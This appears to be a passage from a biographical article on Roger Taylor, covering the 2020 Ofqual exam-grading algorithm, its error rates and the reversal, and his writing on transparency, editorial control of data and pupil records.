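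Ofqual published rules for these appeals on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August, believing that Williamson's office had agreed to them. That evening Williamson telephoned Collier, who would not withdraw the rules. He then telephoned Taylor, who defended them but called the board together at about 10 p.m. Ofqual took the rules down that night. By Sunday evening the board had decided that using teachers' grades was the only workable solution, and the government announced the change on Monday. Students received the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

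The reversal also affected about 450,000 students taking BTECs, which are vocational qualifications. Pearson, which awards them, withdrew its results the evening before they were due so that it could regrade them too. Taylor apologised to these students at the September hearing. By then Collier and the education department's most senior official had both stepped down, as PoliticsHome reported. Taylor's departure became public on 15 December. He told Jess Staufenberg, in *The Interview* (2021), that it would not have helped Ofqual to have "the same grey, old bloke in place".

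### How the model set a grade

For each subject, teachers gave every pupil a centre assessment grade, the grade they thought the pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils within each grade. Ofqual tested 11 possible algorithms for turning this information and past results into final grades, according to the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*. The process it settled on is called statistical standardisation. For an A-level class of more than 15, it had four steps:

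1. Ofqual took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and worked out the share of students at each grade, as the campaign group Scientists for Labour describes.
2. It compared the GCSE results of this year's class with those of the earlier classes, and raised or lowered the shares to match.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, to keep the country's results close to those of previous years.

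If the GCSE results of every student are on record, the second step amounts to this:

Share at a grade this year = school's past share + (share predicted for this year's class − share predicted for past classes)

The predictions come from national data on how students with similar GCSE results usually do at A-level. In a large class, the calculation uses the teachers' ranking of students but not the grades they gave.

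Suppose a class has 20 students, and over the past three years the school's grades in the subject were 20% B, 40% C, 25% D, 10% E and 5% fail, with no A or A*. If this year's class has similar GCSE results to those past students, then before any national adjustment the model gives it four Bs, eight Cs, five Ds, two Es and one fail. The teachers are certain that their best student would have got an A*, but although they rank that student first, the best grade available is a B. The student ranked last fails, even though nobody sat the exam. The top student's own GCSE results count only as part of the class's record. If that record were good enough to add five percentage points at grade A, the class would get one A, which would go to the top student, but still no A*.

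Small classes have too few past results to support a forecast, so Ofqual kept the teachers' grades unchanged in classes of five or fewer, and combined them with the statistical forecast in larger classes of up to about 15.

### How often it was wrong

Ofqual tested the model on 2019, a year for which it had the real exam results. Michelle Meadows, its director for strategy and research, told the committee that on average 98% of the A-level grades and 96% of the GCSE grades in these tests were within one grade of the real result. Assessment experts usually ask for 90%.

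But a student can lose a university place over one grade, and the model got the exact grade right much less often. Huy Duong, who had predicted the scale of the downgrades a week before results day, took the figures from Ofqual's technical report and set them out in a comment on Sherwood (2021), in *An A\*, in Reputation Management?* The model got about 35% of A-level biology grades wrong and about half of those in French. At GCSE it got about a quarter wrong in maths and 45% in history. It was less accurate for smaller groups. A biology grade had almost a 35% chance of being wrong in a group of 49 students and a 45% chance in a group of 24.

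Even these figures are probably too favourable. No teacher rankings existed for 2019, so the tests assumed that schools would rank their students perfectly. Meadows accepted that real rankings would contain some errors, but said that teachers are much better at ranking students than at predicting their grades.

Ofqual found it reassuring that exam marking is also imprecise. If a different senior examiner marked every script, about a quarter of grades might change. This is a good reason not to treat exams as perfect, but it is a weak defence of the model, because Ofqual had tested the model against those same imprecise grades. A student who suspects a marking error can also ask for the script to be checked again, which was impossible in 2020 because there were no scripts.

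### Taylor's argument

Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Taylor thinks this is the wrong lesson. He made his case to the committee, in the statement he submitted the day before as chair of Ofqual, and at greater length in *Is the algorithm working for us?* (Taylor, 2021), a paper for the Centre for Progressive Policy, a think tank. The paper argues that the algorithm did the task it was given, but that the task was unfair.

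Taylor starts from the premise that without an exam, grades can only be forecast. He gave the MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A and reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. In a normal year, 200 of them would have a bad day and get a B, but nobody can tell beforehand which 200.

If ministers also insist that grades stay at past levels, Ofqual has to pick 200 students and lower their grades. If nothing distinguishes those 200 from the other 800, then 160 of them would have got their A in an exam, and 160 of the students who keep an A would have missed it. The total of 320 wrong grades out of 1,000 is close to the "roughly a third" that Taylor told the committee was the real proportion. He said Ofqual was trying to find a fair way to distribute that risk.

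Taylor then argues that people will not accept a decision about their future made in this way. A student who does badly in an exam has at least had the chance to do well, but a student marked down by a forecast has not, and may be right to feel cheated. The grades lacked legitimacy, meaning acceptance by the people affected that a decision was made in a way that may rightly bind them. Even a process as accurate as the data allow can lack it. Taylor concludes that the fault lay in the task. "It was the human decision making that failed," he said in the Centre for Progressive Policy's *Ex head of Ofqual argues failure to learn lessons of 2020* (2021).

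The argument rules out a malfunction as the cause. Jo-Anne Baird, who sat on one of Ofqual's advisory groups, also thought the algorithm was the best available given the limit on grade inflation, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. But Taylor's own example shows that this limit made the national totals more accurate and individual grades less accurate, so Ofqual was not simply trading legitimacy for accuracy. If it had given all 1,000 students in the example an A, only 200 grades would have been wrong, and none of them too low.

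Real teachers were less reliable than this example implies. Meadows cited research showing that about a third of the grades they predict for university applications are too high and a sixth too low. Ministers also had decent reasons to hold grades down, since inflated results are unfair to the next year's applicants and favour schools with optimistic teachers. By 2021 Taylor thought ministers should have accepted inflation and paid for more university places. That would have had drawbacks too. Staufenberg noted that teachers in June 2021 were reporting that students with top predicted grades had no offers, because universities had admitted so many people the year before.

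Taylor went too far in also claiming that no process can keep the public's confidence unless it lets students affect their fate in a fair test. The teachers' grades involved no such test, yet switching to them ended the crisis, although one MP on the committee said he was getting more complaints about the consequences of the reversal than he had about the original A-level results. Most students seem to have been unable to accept being marked down by a forecast, but to have minded a forecast much less when it was generous. Taylor came close to saying so when he told Staufenberg that the advantage of teachers' grades is that "they allow for a significant amount of inflation".

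### The objections

The most obvious unfairness was the treatment of small classes, which are more common in private schools. A private school with five students in a subject kept its teachers' grades, while a sixth-form college with 50 did not. Taylor said that Ofqual had known about this and found no solution, but that standardisation still gave private schools less of an advantage than teachers' grades alone would have. He may well be right, but that does not help a college student competing with a private school student for the same university place.

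On social class, the two sides used different measures. According to the education department's figures, standardisation had lowered results at grade C and above by 10.42 percentage points for poorer students and 8.34 for better-off ones. Ofqual answered that students' final grades were what mattered, and that the gaps between groups in those grades were much the same as in earlier years. Both can be true if teachers had graded poorer students more generously. Taylor went further in 2021 and called teachers' grades "in many ways more biased" than the standardised ones. However, Ofqual's *Bias in teacher assessment results* (2021) reported no evidence that the teachers' grades of 2020 had systematically disadvantaged any group.

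Critics also objected to the secrecy. In July 2020 the committee asked Ofqual to publish the model immediately, but Ofqual released the full details only on results day. Taylor argued that teachers might have gamed a model they understood, and that students could later have used it to work out their results early. Duong accepted the first reason but pointed out that it did not justify withholding the error rates, because knowing that a model gets half of all French grades wrong does not help anyone game it. Taylor wrote in 2021 that Ofqual had raised the problem of accuracy in its spring consultation and at a summer symposium. Sherwood, a consultant who writes often about exam grades, replied that the consultation dealt mainly with the accuracy of teachers and that the symposium was only three weeks before the results.

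The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual two experts that spring, and Ofqual asked them to sign a five-year confidentiality agreement. The society's president and a vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), told Taylor in a letter that this would have stopped the experts from discussing how Ofqual chose the model or who set the limit on grade inflation. They had sent questions about the terms on 13 May and waited 51 days for a reply, which did not answer them. Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms* reported that Taylor called the approach "normal and entirely ethical" and said the experts would have been free to comment on the model itself. Ofqual did have ten outside advisers, including a member of the society's education policy group. But it needed public confidence, and so had a strong reason to want critics who could speak freely.

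At the society's request, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, reviewed how all four UK nations had built their models. It reported in March 2021 that public confidence would have been very hard to win whatever the nations did, which supports Taylor. It also found that the exam bodies had trusted their models too much, and that more outside technical challenge and more openness about the models' limits would have helped.

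Ofqual had plenty of warning. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) noted that, before the results, the Sutton Trust, an education charity, and researchers at University College London had told the committee that the model might penalise improving schools and strong students in weak ones. Jon Coles, who runs the country's largest group of academy schools, pressed Ofqual and Williamson. According to Tes' *Williamson admits ‘many mistakes’ made in DfE Covid response* (2025), Coles told the Covid inquiry that Williamson had replied that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson did not recall saying this, but conceded there had been "groupthink" about standardisation.

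Taylor answered that Ofqual had taken Coles seriously and tested giving teachers' grades more weight, but that this made the results less accurate. Scotland's model had given them more weight, and the public rejected that too. Ofqual had also identified about 0.2% of results as likely anomalies, mainly strong students in historically weak schools, and left them for appeal. Booth, in *Ex-Ofqual chair* (2021), reported that Ofqual's lawyers had advised that changing some grades in advance might lead the courts to reject the whole scheme. That advice explains why Ofqual did not correct the oddest results, but it does not address the far larger number of students whose grades were wrong in ways that nobody could detect.

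### Should Ofqual have refused?

The sharpest criticism came from Duong, who argued in a comment on the Schools Week profile *Roger Taylor* (2021) that anyone whose client sets an unsolvable problem has a professional duty to say so, and an ethical duty to object if the solution sacrifices individuals. Ofqual had at least met the first duty in March 2020, when it told ministers that fair moderation might be impossible. It raised the risks again with a group of ministers in May and with Downing Street on 7 August.

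Taylor's answer was that "politics is for politicians". He thought elected ministers should decide how to award grades in a pandemic, and that a regulator would exceed its role if it overruled them because it doubted the public would accept their policy. He wrote in his 2021 paper, which Booth quoted, that it would have been "foolish" for Ofqual to oppose the government over a policy that stakeholders supported.

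This is a good reason for not overruling ministers on whether to hold exams, but a weaker one for going along with the grades that followed, because Parliament had made public confidence one of Ofqual's objectives. Taylor had told the MPs that Ofqual could decline a direction that contradicted its duties. In his written statement, he said that it "could have rejected this" direction but judged the policy to be in students' interests. The law therefore left the judgement to Ofqual, and its judgement turned out to be wrong. Taylor partly accepted this, telling Staufenberg that "we could have worked out early on" that the approach was unacceptable.

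His 2021 paper also presents Ofqual too favourably on one point. He wrote that Ofqual had put forward two options consistent with its main objective, socially distanced exams and a leaving certificate that would not count as an A-level, and that the government had rejected both. Sherwood checked this against the paper of 16 March and found that Ofqual had considered 11 options and discarded eight, including the certificate. Its shortlist of three included statistically moderated teachers' estimates, the policy that failed. In September 2020 Taylor had said, more modestly, that the certificate would have been worth considering if ministers insisted on calculated grades.

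### Holding both chairs

Throughout the crisis, Taylor chaired the CDEI, which was then finishing its review of bias in algorithms. On the day of the reversal, Byline Times' *Exams Watchdog Boss Flouted Concerns on Algorithm Bias* (2020) accused him of ignoring the centre's advice. In its interim report of July 2019, the centre had warned that algorithms can reinforce "biases in underlying datasets", mentioned socioeconomic background in particular, and said that people need some transparency about how an algorithm performs in order to trust it.

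The charge about transparency is fair, but the charge about bias is only partly fair, because Ofqual checked for bias between groups and found that the usual gaps had not widened. Taylor admitted to the committee that the model reproduced the effects of unequal schooling, as exams do, and said it would have been wrong for Ofqual to correct for them. But an exam lets a student do better than the school's record suggests. The student in the worked example above gets a B because of other people's results, and comparing group averages would not show that.

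The CDEI was not responsible for the model. Meadows said that Ofqual took the decisions after working with about 20 technical experts from the exam boards. She said its outside advisers came from bodies including the schools inspectorate, the university admissions service and Oxford University, but did not mention the CDEI. The MPs did not ask Taylor about the CDEI either. The centre could not examine Ofqual's model without an invitation, but Taylor, who chaired both bodies, could have given it one.

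If he had done so, people would have had reason to doubt the verdict, since the centre would have been reviewing its own chair's work. The Institute for the Future of Work listed his dual role among the obstacles or conflicts that closer work between departments would have revealed. The New Statesman (2020) argued that his part in the affair had damaged the centre's reputation and urged ministers to put the centre's independence into law. Taylor had told MPs the year before that such a law would make no practical difference.

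## Writing and advisory work on who controls data

Between 2013 and 2016, Taylor developed the argument that an organisation that holds the records of its own work controls what anyone else can find out about it. Publishing more does not change this if the organisation still chooses what to publish, so he argued that citizens, and the groups that act for them, need some control over the data itself. Four years after he co-wrote a book arguing against this kind of control over information, Ofqual, which he chaired, published its grading model's error rates only on results day.

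### Patients and their records

Taylor's first book, *God bless the NHS* (2013), opens at the press conference where Robert Francis presented his report on Stafford Hospital. (King's College London dates the book to 2014, but an extract was in print by March 2013.) Taylor attacked what he called the "big lie" that the NHS gives equally good care everywhere. He wrote that for much of that care "we really don't know whether it is safe or effective" (quoted in Prospect's review of *NHS SOS* and Taylor's book). He thought this undercut the usual debate about private providers, because if nobody can tell a good service from a bad one, competition will produce only cheap ones.

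Part of his remedy was to give patients their own records. In *Everybody loses, everybody wins*, Taylor (2013) described patients who could read everything doctors had noted about them, add their own symptoms, and share the record with anyone they liked. They would use it to check that they were getting the agreed treatment, or feed it into software that looks for clashes between drugs.

Veronica Beechey, a former lead governor of a London hospital trust, reviewed Taylor's book *God Bless the NHS* for openDemocracy. She has complex medical conditions and wanted a partnership with her doctors, and she found Taylor's idea of the patient as "captain of the team" absurd. She also noted that only 1–2% of the 800 or more members of an older people's group in Hackney used the internet or wanted to. She was most troubled by Taylor's enthusiasm for people tracking their own diet, work and health and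 passing the results to researchers and drug companies, which she thought raised major privacy questions.

Taylor had accepted that many patients could not manage their own records. He expected that if others did more for themselves, staff would have more time for those who couldn't, though a health service short of money might keep the saving. Another limit, which Beechey did not raise, is that a record shows a patient only what one hospital did in one case, so she cannot tell from it whether the hospital treats people like her worse than others.

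### Why publishing is not enough

Taylor and Kelsey, in *Transparency and the Open Society* (2016), took up that problem. They defined transparency by what the person affected can find out, whereas most definitions start from how much an institution publishes. Their theoretical section, *Definitions and models* (2016), has three steps:

1. The aim of transparency is fairness, so a system is transparent to the degree that the people it affects can tell whether it is fair.
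2. They cannot tell this without seeing how the system treats whole populations.
3. For that, organisations have to share data, which takes new institutions, and publishing in the traditional way will not do.

The third step is the least obvious. Suppose a lender receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups and approves 60 from each.

| Applicants | Group A approved | Group B approved |
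|---|---|---|
| Higher incomes | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Lower incomes | 4 of 20 (20%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Applicants from group A do worse at each level of income. If the lender publishes only the bottom row, every figure is true, but the lender looks even-handed. An outsider can discover the difference only with the individual records or a table that the lender has no reason to publish.

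Taylor and Kelsey called this power to choose *editorial control*. Officials can exercise it at any stage, from deciding what to record to analysing and presenting the results, and may do so without meaning to hide anything. One of their examples was the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, an international scheme for disclosing what governments earn from oil, gas and mining. They wrote that the scheme produces a good deal of information, but too often not the information a concerned citizen would need to establish whether ministers are selling contracts for bribes.

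*Transparency and the Open Society*, an essay Taylor wrote for the online magazine Discover Society under the same title as the book, compares this with a trial. Each side in court must hand over material evidence and let the other side question its witnesses. A government department that publishes its own analysis but refuses access to the underlying records is offering evidence that nobody can cross-examine. Releasing more material does not help either, since lawyers who have to disclose one damaging file sometimes hide it among 15,000 others.

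His main British example was the Work Capability Assessment, the test that decides whether people claiming sickness benefits are fit to work. Claimants complained that the threat of losing their income was damaging their mental health. The government appointed an independent reviewer, who recommended improvements. In 2015 researchers at Liverpool and Oxford found that suicide rates were higher in areas where more people were taking the test. But they had only area averages, so the people who died might not have taken the test. The government rejected the link as unproven. When a parliamentary committee asked for the individual data, Iain Duncan Smith, the minister responsible, replied that compiling it would not be a good use of resources.

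The case supports Taylor's argument well, because the department could dismiss the research for lacking data that the department itself held. Individual records might not have settled the dispute, because people on sickness benefits already have a higher risk of suicide, and researchers would still have had to find untested claimants who were otherwise similar. But both sides could have used the records to argue about that comparison, which they could not do with area averages.

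Taylor contrasted it with a case from the United States, which differed because a court had the power to order disclosure. Customers had sued car finance companies for racial discrimination. The companies denied any bias, but the courts made them give the plaintiffs' lawyers their complete loan books. The lawyers used these to show that African Americans were systematically worse off and that the companies' explanations for this were flawed.

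### Who gets the data

In *Transparency 2.0*, the part of the book about newer approaches, Taylor and Kelsey distinguished two kinds of data sharing, neither of which would put everyone's records online. Citizens could receive the data held about them, in a form that let them check how an organisation had classified them. Bodies outside government would receive data about a whole population and could draw their own conclusions from it.

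They used Dr Foster as their model for sharing population data. They explained in the book's *Introduction* that the government let the research unit at Imperial College London use identifiable records of every NHS hospital treatment in England. The unit had to keep the records confidential and work under an independent ethical framework, but it could publish anonymised analysis if this was in the public interest. This allowed journalists to report a hospital's death rate without seeing any patient's records.

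It is a good answer to the fear that more transparency must mean less privacy. But it only adds one more organisation that can see the data, and patients and hospitals have to trust that organisation too. The access also depended on the government's permission and was not a right.

Taylor thought machine learning would make the problem worse. With a fixed formula, a citizen can at least ask what it is and what evidence supports it. A system that keeps adjusting to new data may treat a person according to a rule that applied only at that moment. This is less of an obstacle to his own approach than he implied, because an auditor can compare outcomes across a population, such as whom the system refused, even if nobody knows the rule or can explain each refusal.

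### Limits and objections

In the essay, Taylor accepted that organisations sometimes need sole control over data for national security, and that ending such control may not be worthwhile in trivial cases. He wanted a mechanism to break it where the public risks are significant and the public benefit is small.

He and Kelsey also listed the burdens of openness in *Critiques of transparency*. Staff have to remove private details, clean up inconsistent records and explain them to outsiders. Organisations then put effort into gaming or disputing the figures. They thought these burdens were irrelevant where people have a right to information, but fair to consider where openness is a means to something else.

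Reid (2017), in *Book review*, recommended the book and found its account of transparency convincing in many ways. But he objected that Taylor and Kelsey never fully say what fair treatment is, though their whole definition depends on it. He also objected that calling for "reasonable" and "fair" disclosure only postpones the argument about how much to disclose. And he doubted that wider awareness of a problem would necessarily give citizens more power to act on it. Taylor and Kelsey themselves describe their belief that information can always find some leverage as perhaps a "faith".

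The first objection is the easiest to answer, because people who disagree about fairness can use the same records. One critic of the lender above might want to compare applicants with similar incomes, while another might think income itself reflects past discrimination, but both need the full table to make their case. Reid's doubt about power is harder to answer, because publishing Stafford's death rate had not made its managers look into patients' care.

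A former member of the London Assembly, commenting under Reid's review, complained more bluntly that members were supposed to hold the mayor to account but could not see the relevant documents, and that officials delayed or ignored their requests. The commenter wanted laws to force disclosure and thought it hopeless to rely on good behaviour.

In *Transparency 1.0* (2016), Taylor and Kelsey rejected regulators as a substitute for checking by outsiders, because regulators can come to serve the bodies they oversee and a single regulator offers only one view. Two years later, Taylor was chairing the CDEI and arguing that sector regulators should lead on AI. The positions are compatible if regulators enforce the rules and outsiders can check the results, but his case for sector regulators would have been stronger if he had given outsiders a larger part in it.

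### From careers advice to pupil records

Taylor advised the Care Quality Commission on intelligence, chaired the Open Public Services Network at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), and sat on an advisory group for the probation inspectorate. He also worked on data for the Careers & Enterprise Company, which the RSA's profile, *Roger Taylor*, describes as a social enterprise that helps young people move from education into work.

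In his 2021 paper on the exam grades, Taylor argued that recruitment algorithms threaten the purpose of qualifications. Grades give pupils a reason to learn and let young people without connections prove what they can do, but only if employers care about grades. Many employers now use their own tests instead. Some of these are games that take minutes and are meant to measure intelligence or traits such as resilience, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Algorithmic hiring systems*, and some providers analyse candidates' faces in video interviews. If a firm chooses staff by their results in a game, pupils gain less from two years' work towards an A-level.

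Taylor did not oppose these tools. The Centre for Progressive Policy summarised his paper as showing that algorithms were helping elite employers to recruit more diversely. A more diverse intake is worth having, but it does not prove that a test selects people who will do the job well. Checking that would require the scores of both rejected and hired candidates, which the employers and their suppliers hold. Taylor's 2016 argument applies to these employers and suppliers as much as to a government department.

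Taylor told Staufenberg that the Department for Education should urgently make sure every student has a "digitised record" of their achievements and qualifications. The record would keep certificates in one place, and students asked Ofqual for copies of certificates more often than anything else. It would also let others see grades in context, which he thought might particularly help disadvantaged pupils, who often have a "thinner file". In the long run, any single grade would matter less.

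In the interview he did not go into who would hold such a record, or who could see and correct it, and those questions present most of the difficulty. If the department holds the only copy, employers can trust it, but the state acquires a file on every young person and decides how else to use it. Letting pupils hold their own copies would fit Taylor's earlier argument better, with a digital signature from the exam board so that an employer can tell whether anyone has altered a grade.

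Pupils could then choose who sees the record. That choice would mean little if every employer demanded the whole file, since an applicant who refused would seem to be hiding something. The law would probably have to limit what employers may ask for. Different entries would need different correction rules. A pupil should be able to have the school fix a wrong date, appeal a grade, and attach a reply to a teacher's assessment, but not rewrite the assessment. Someone other than the school would have to settle disputes.

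A grade B is more impressive from a school where few pupils get one, but a pupil's own file cannot provide that context, so somebody has to hold the other pupils' results too. An employer's software could instead use those results to mark down a strong applicant from a weak school, much as Ofqual's model did.

A fuller record may not be fairer either. If it includes music exams, trips abroad and unpaid work experience, better-off pupils will have more to put in it, and pupils with little to record will look worse by comparison. It would help disadvantaged pupils mainly if it recorded things that every school offers, or responsibilities such as caring for a relative, which some pupils would rather keep private.

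The University of Oxford's *Datafication of education* raises privacy, consent and ownership as problems with pupil data generally, especially given the large role of companies. It suggests that governments neglect these questions because they see data as a way to make education fair, which is close to Taylor's own hope. Privacy International's *Transparent citizens and opaque government* gives a practical warning about sharing data on whole populations. At an event for building apps from the National Pupil Database, the government's records on pupils in England, one participant needed only minutes to raise serious doubts about the anonymisation. Removing names does not hide the identity of a pupil who was the only one at a small school to take a certain set of subjects. This is a reason to prefer the Imperial arrangement to releasing files.

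### King's College London

Taylor is now an honorary professor at King's College London and impact lead of its Centre for Data Futures. Sylvie Delacroix directs the centre, which King's describes as studying how people can take part in decisions about data-reliant tools, from data collection to interface design. The first research interest listed on his King's profile, *Roger Taylor*, is new models of control over data "to allow contestability" of the effects of AI and algorithmic systems. This goes a step beyond the 2016 book, because a person contesting a decision needs both evidence that it was unfair and someone obliged to hear the complaint.

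On 9 June 2025 the centre held a symposium on the National Data Library, a government plan, then still being scoped, to make public data easier to use for research and AI. King's College London's *The UK National Data Library Symposium* lists Taylor among the attendees. *Developing the UK National Data Library for public benefit* (Worth, Gurumoorthy and Simperl, 2025) reports the main points but attributes none to him. Speakers wanted the library to help people reach existing collections without gathering everything in one place. They also wanted councils, civil society and individuals to have a larger part in the plan. One project had already collected about 130 requests for datasets, and the obstacles included slow decisions and complicated application forms.

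Leaving data where it is helps protect privacy. Speakers pointed to OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers send their analysis to the health records and get back only the results. But leaving data in place also leaves each department holding its own records. If a department could still refuse an application, the researchers who wanted to study benefit assessments and suicide would be no better off than they were in 2015. By Taylor's standard, the most important question about the library is who can overrule such a refusal.
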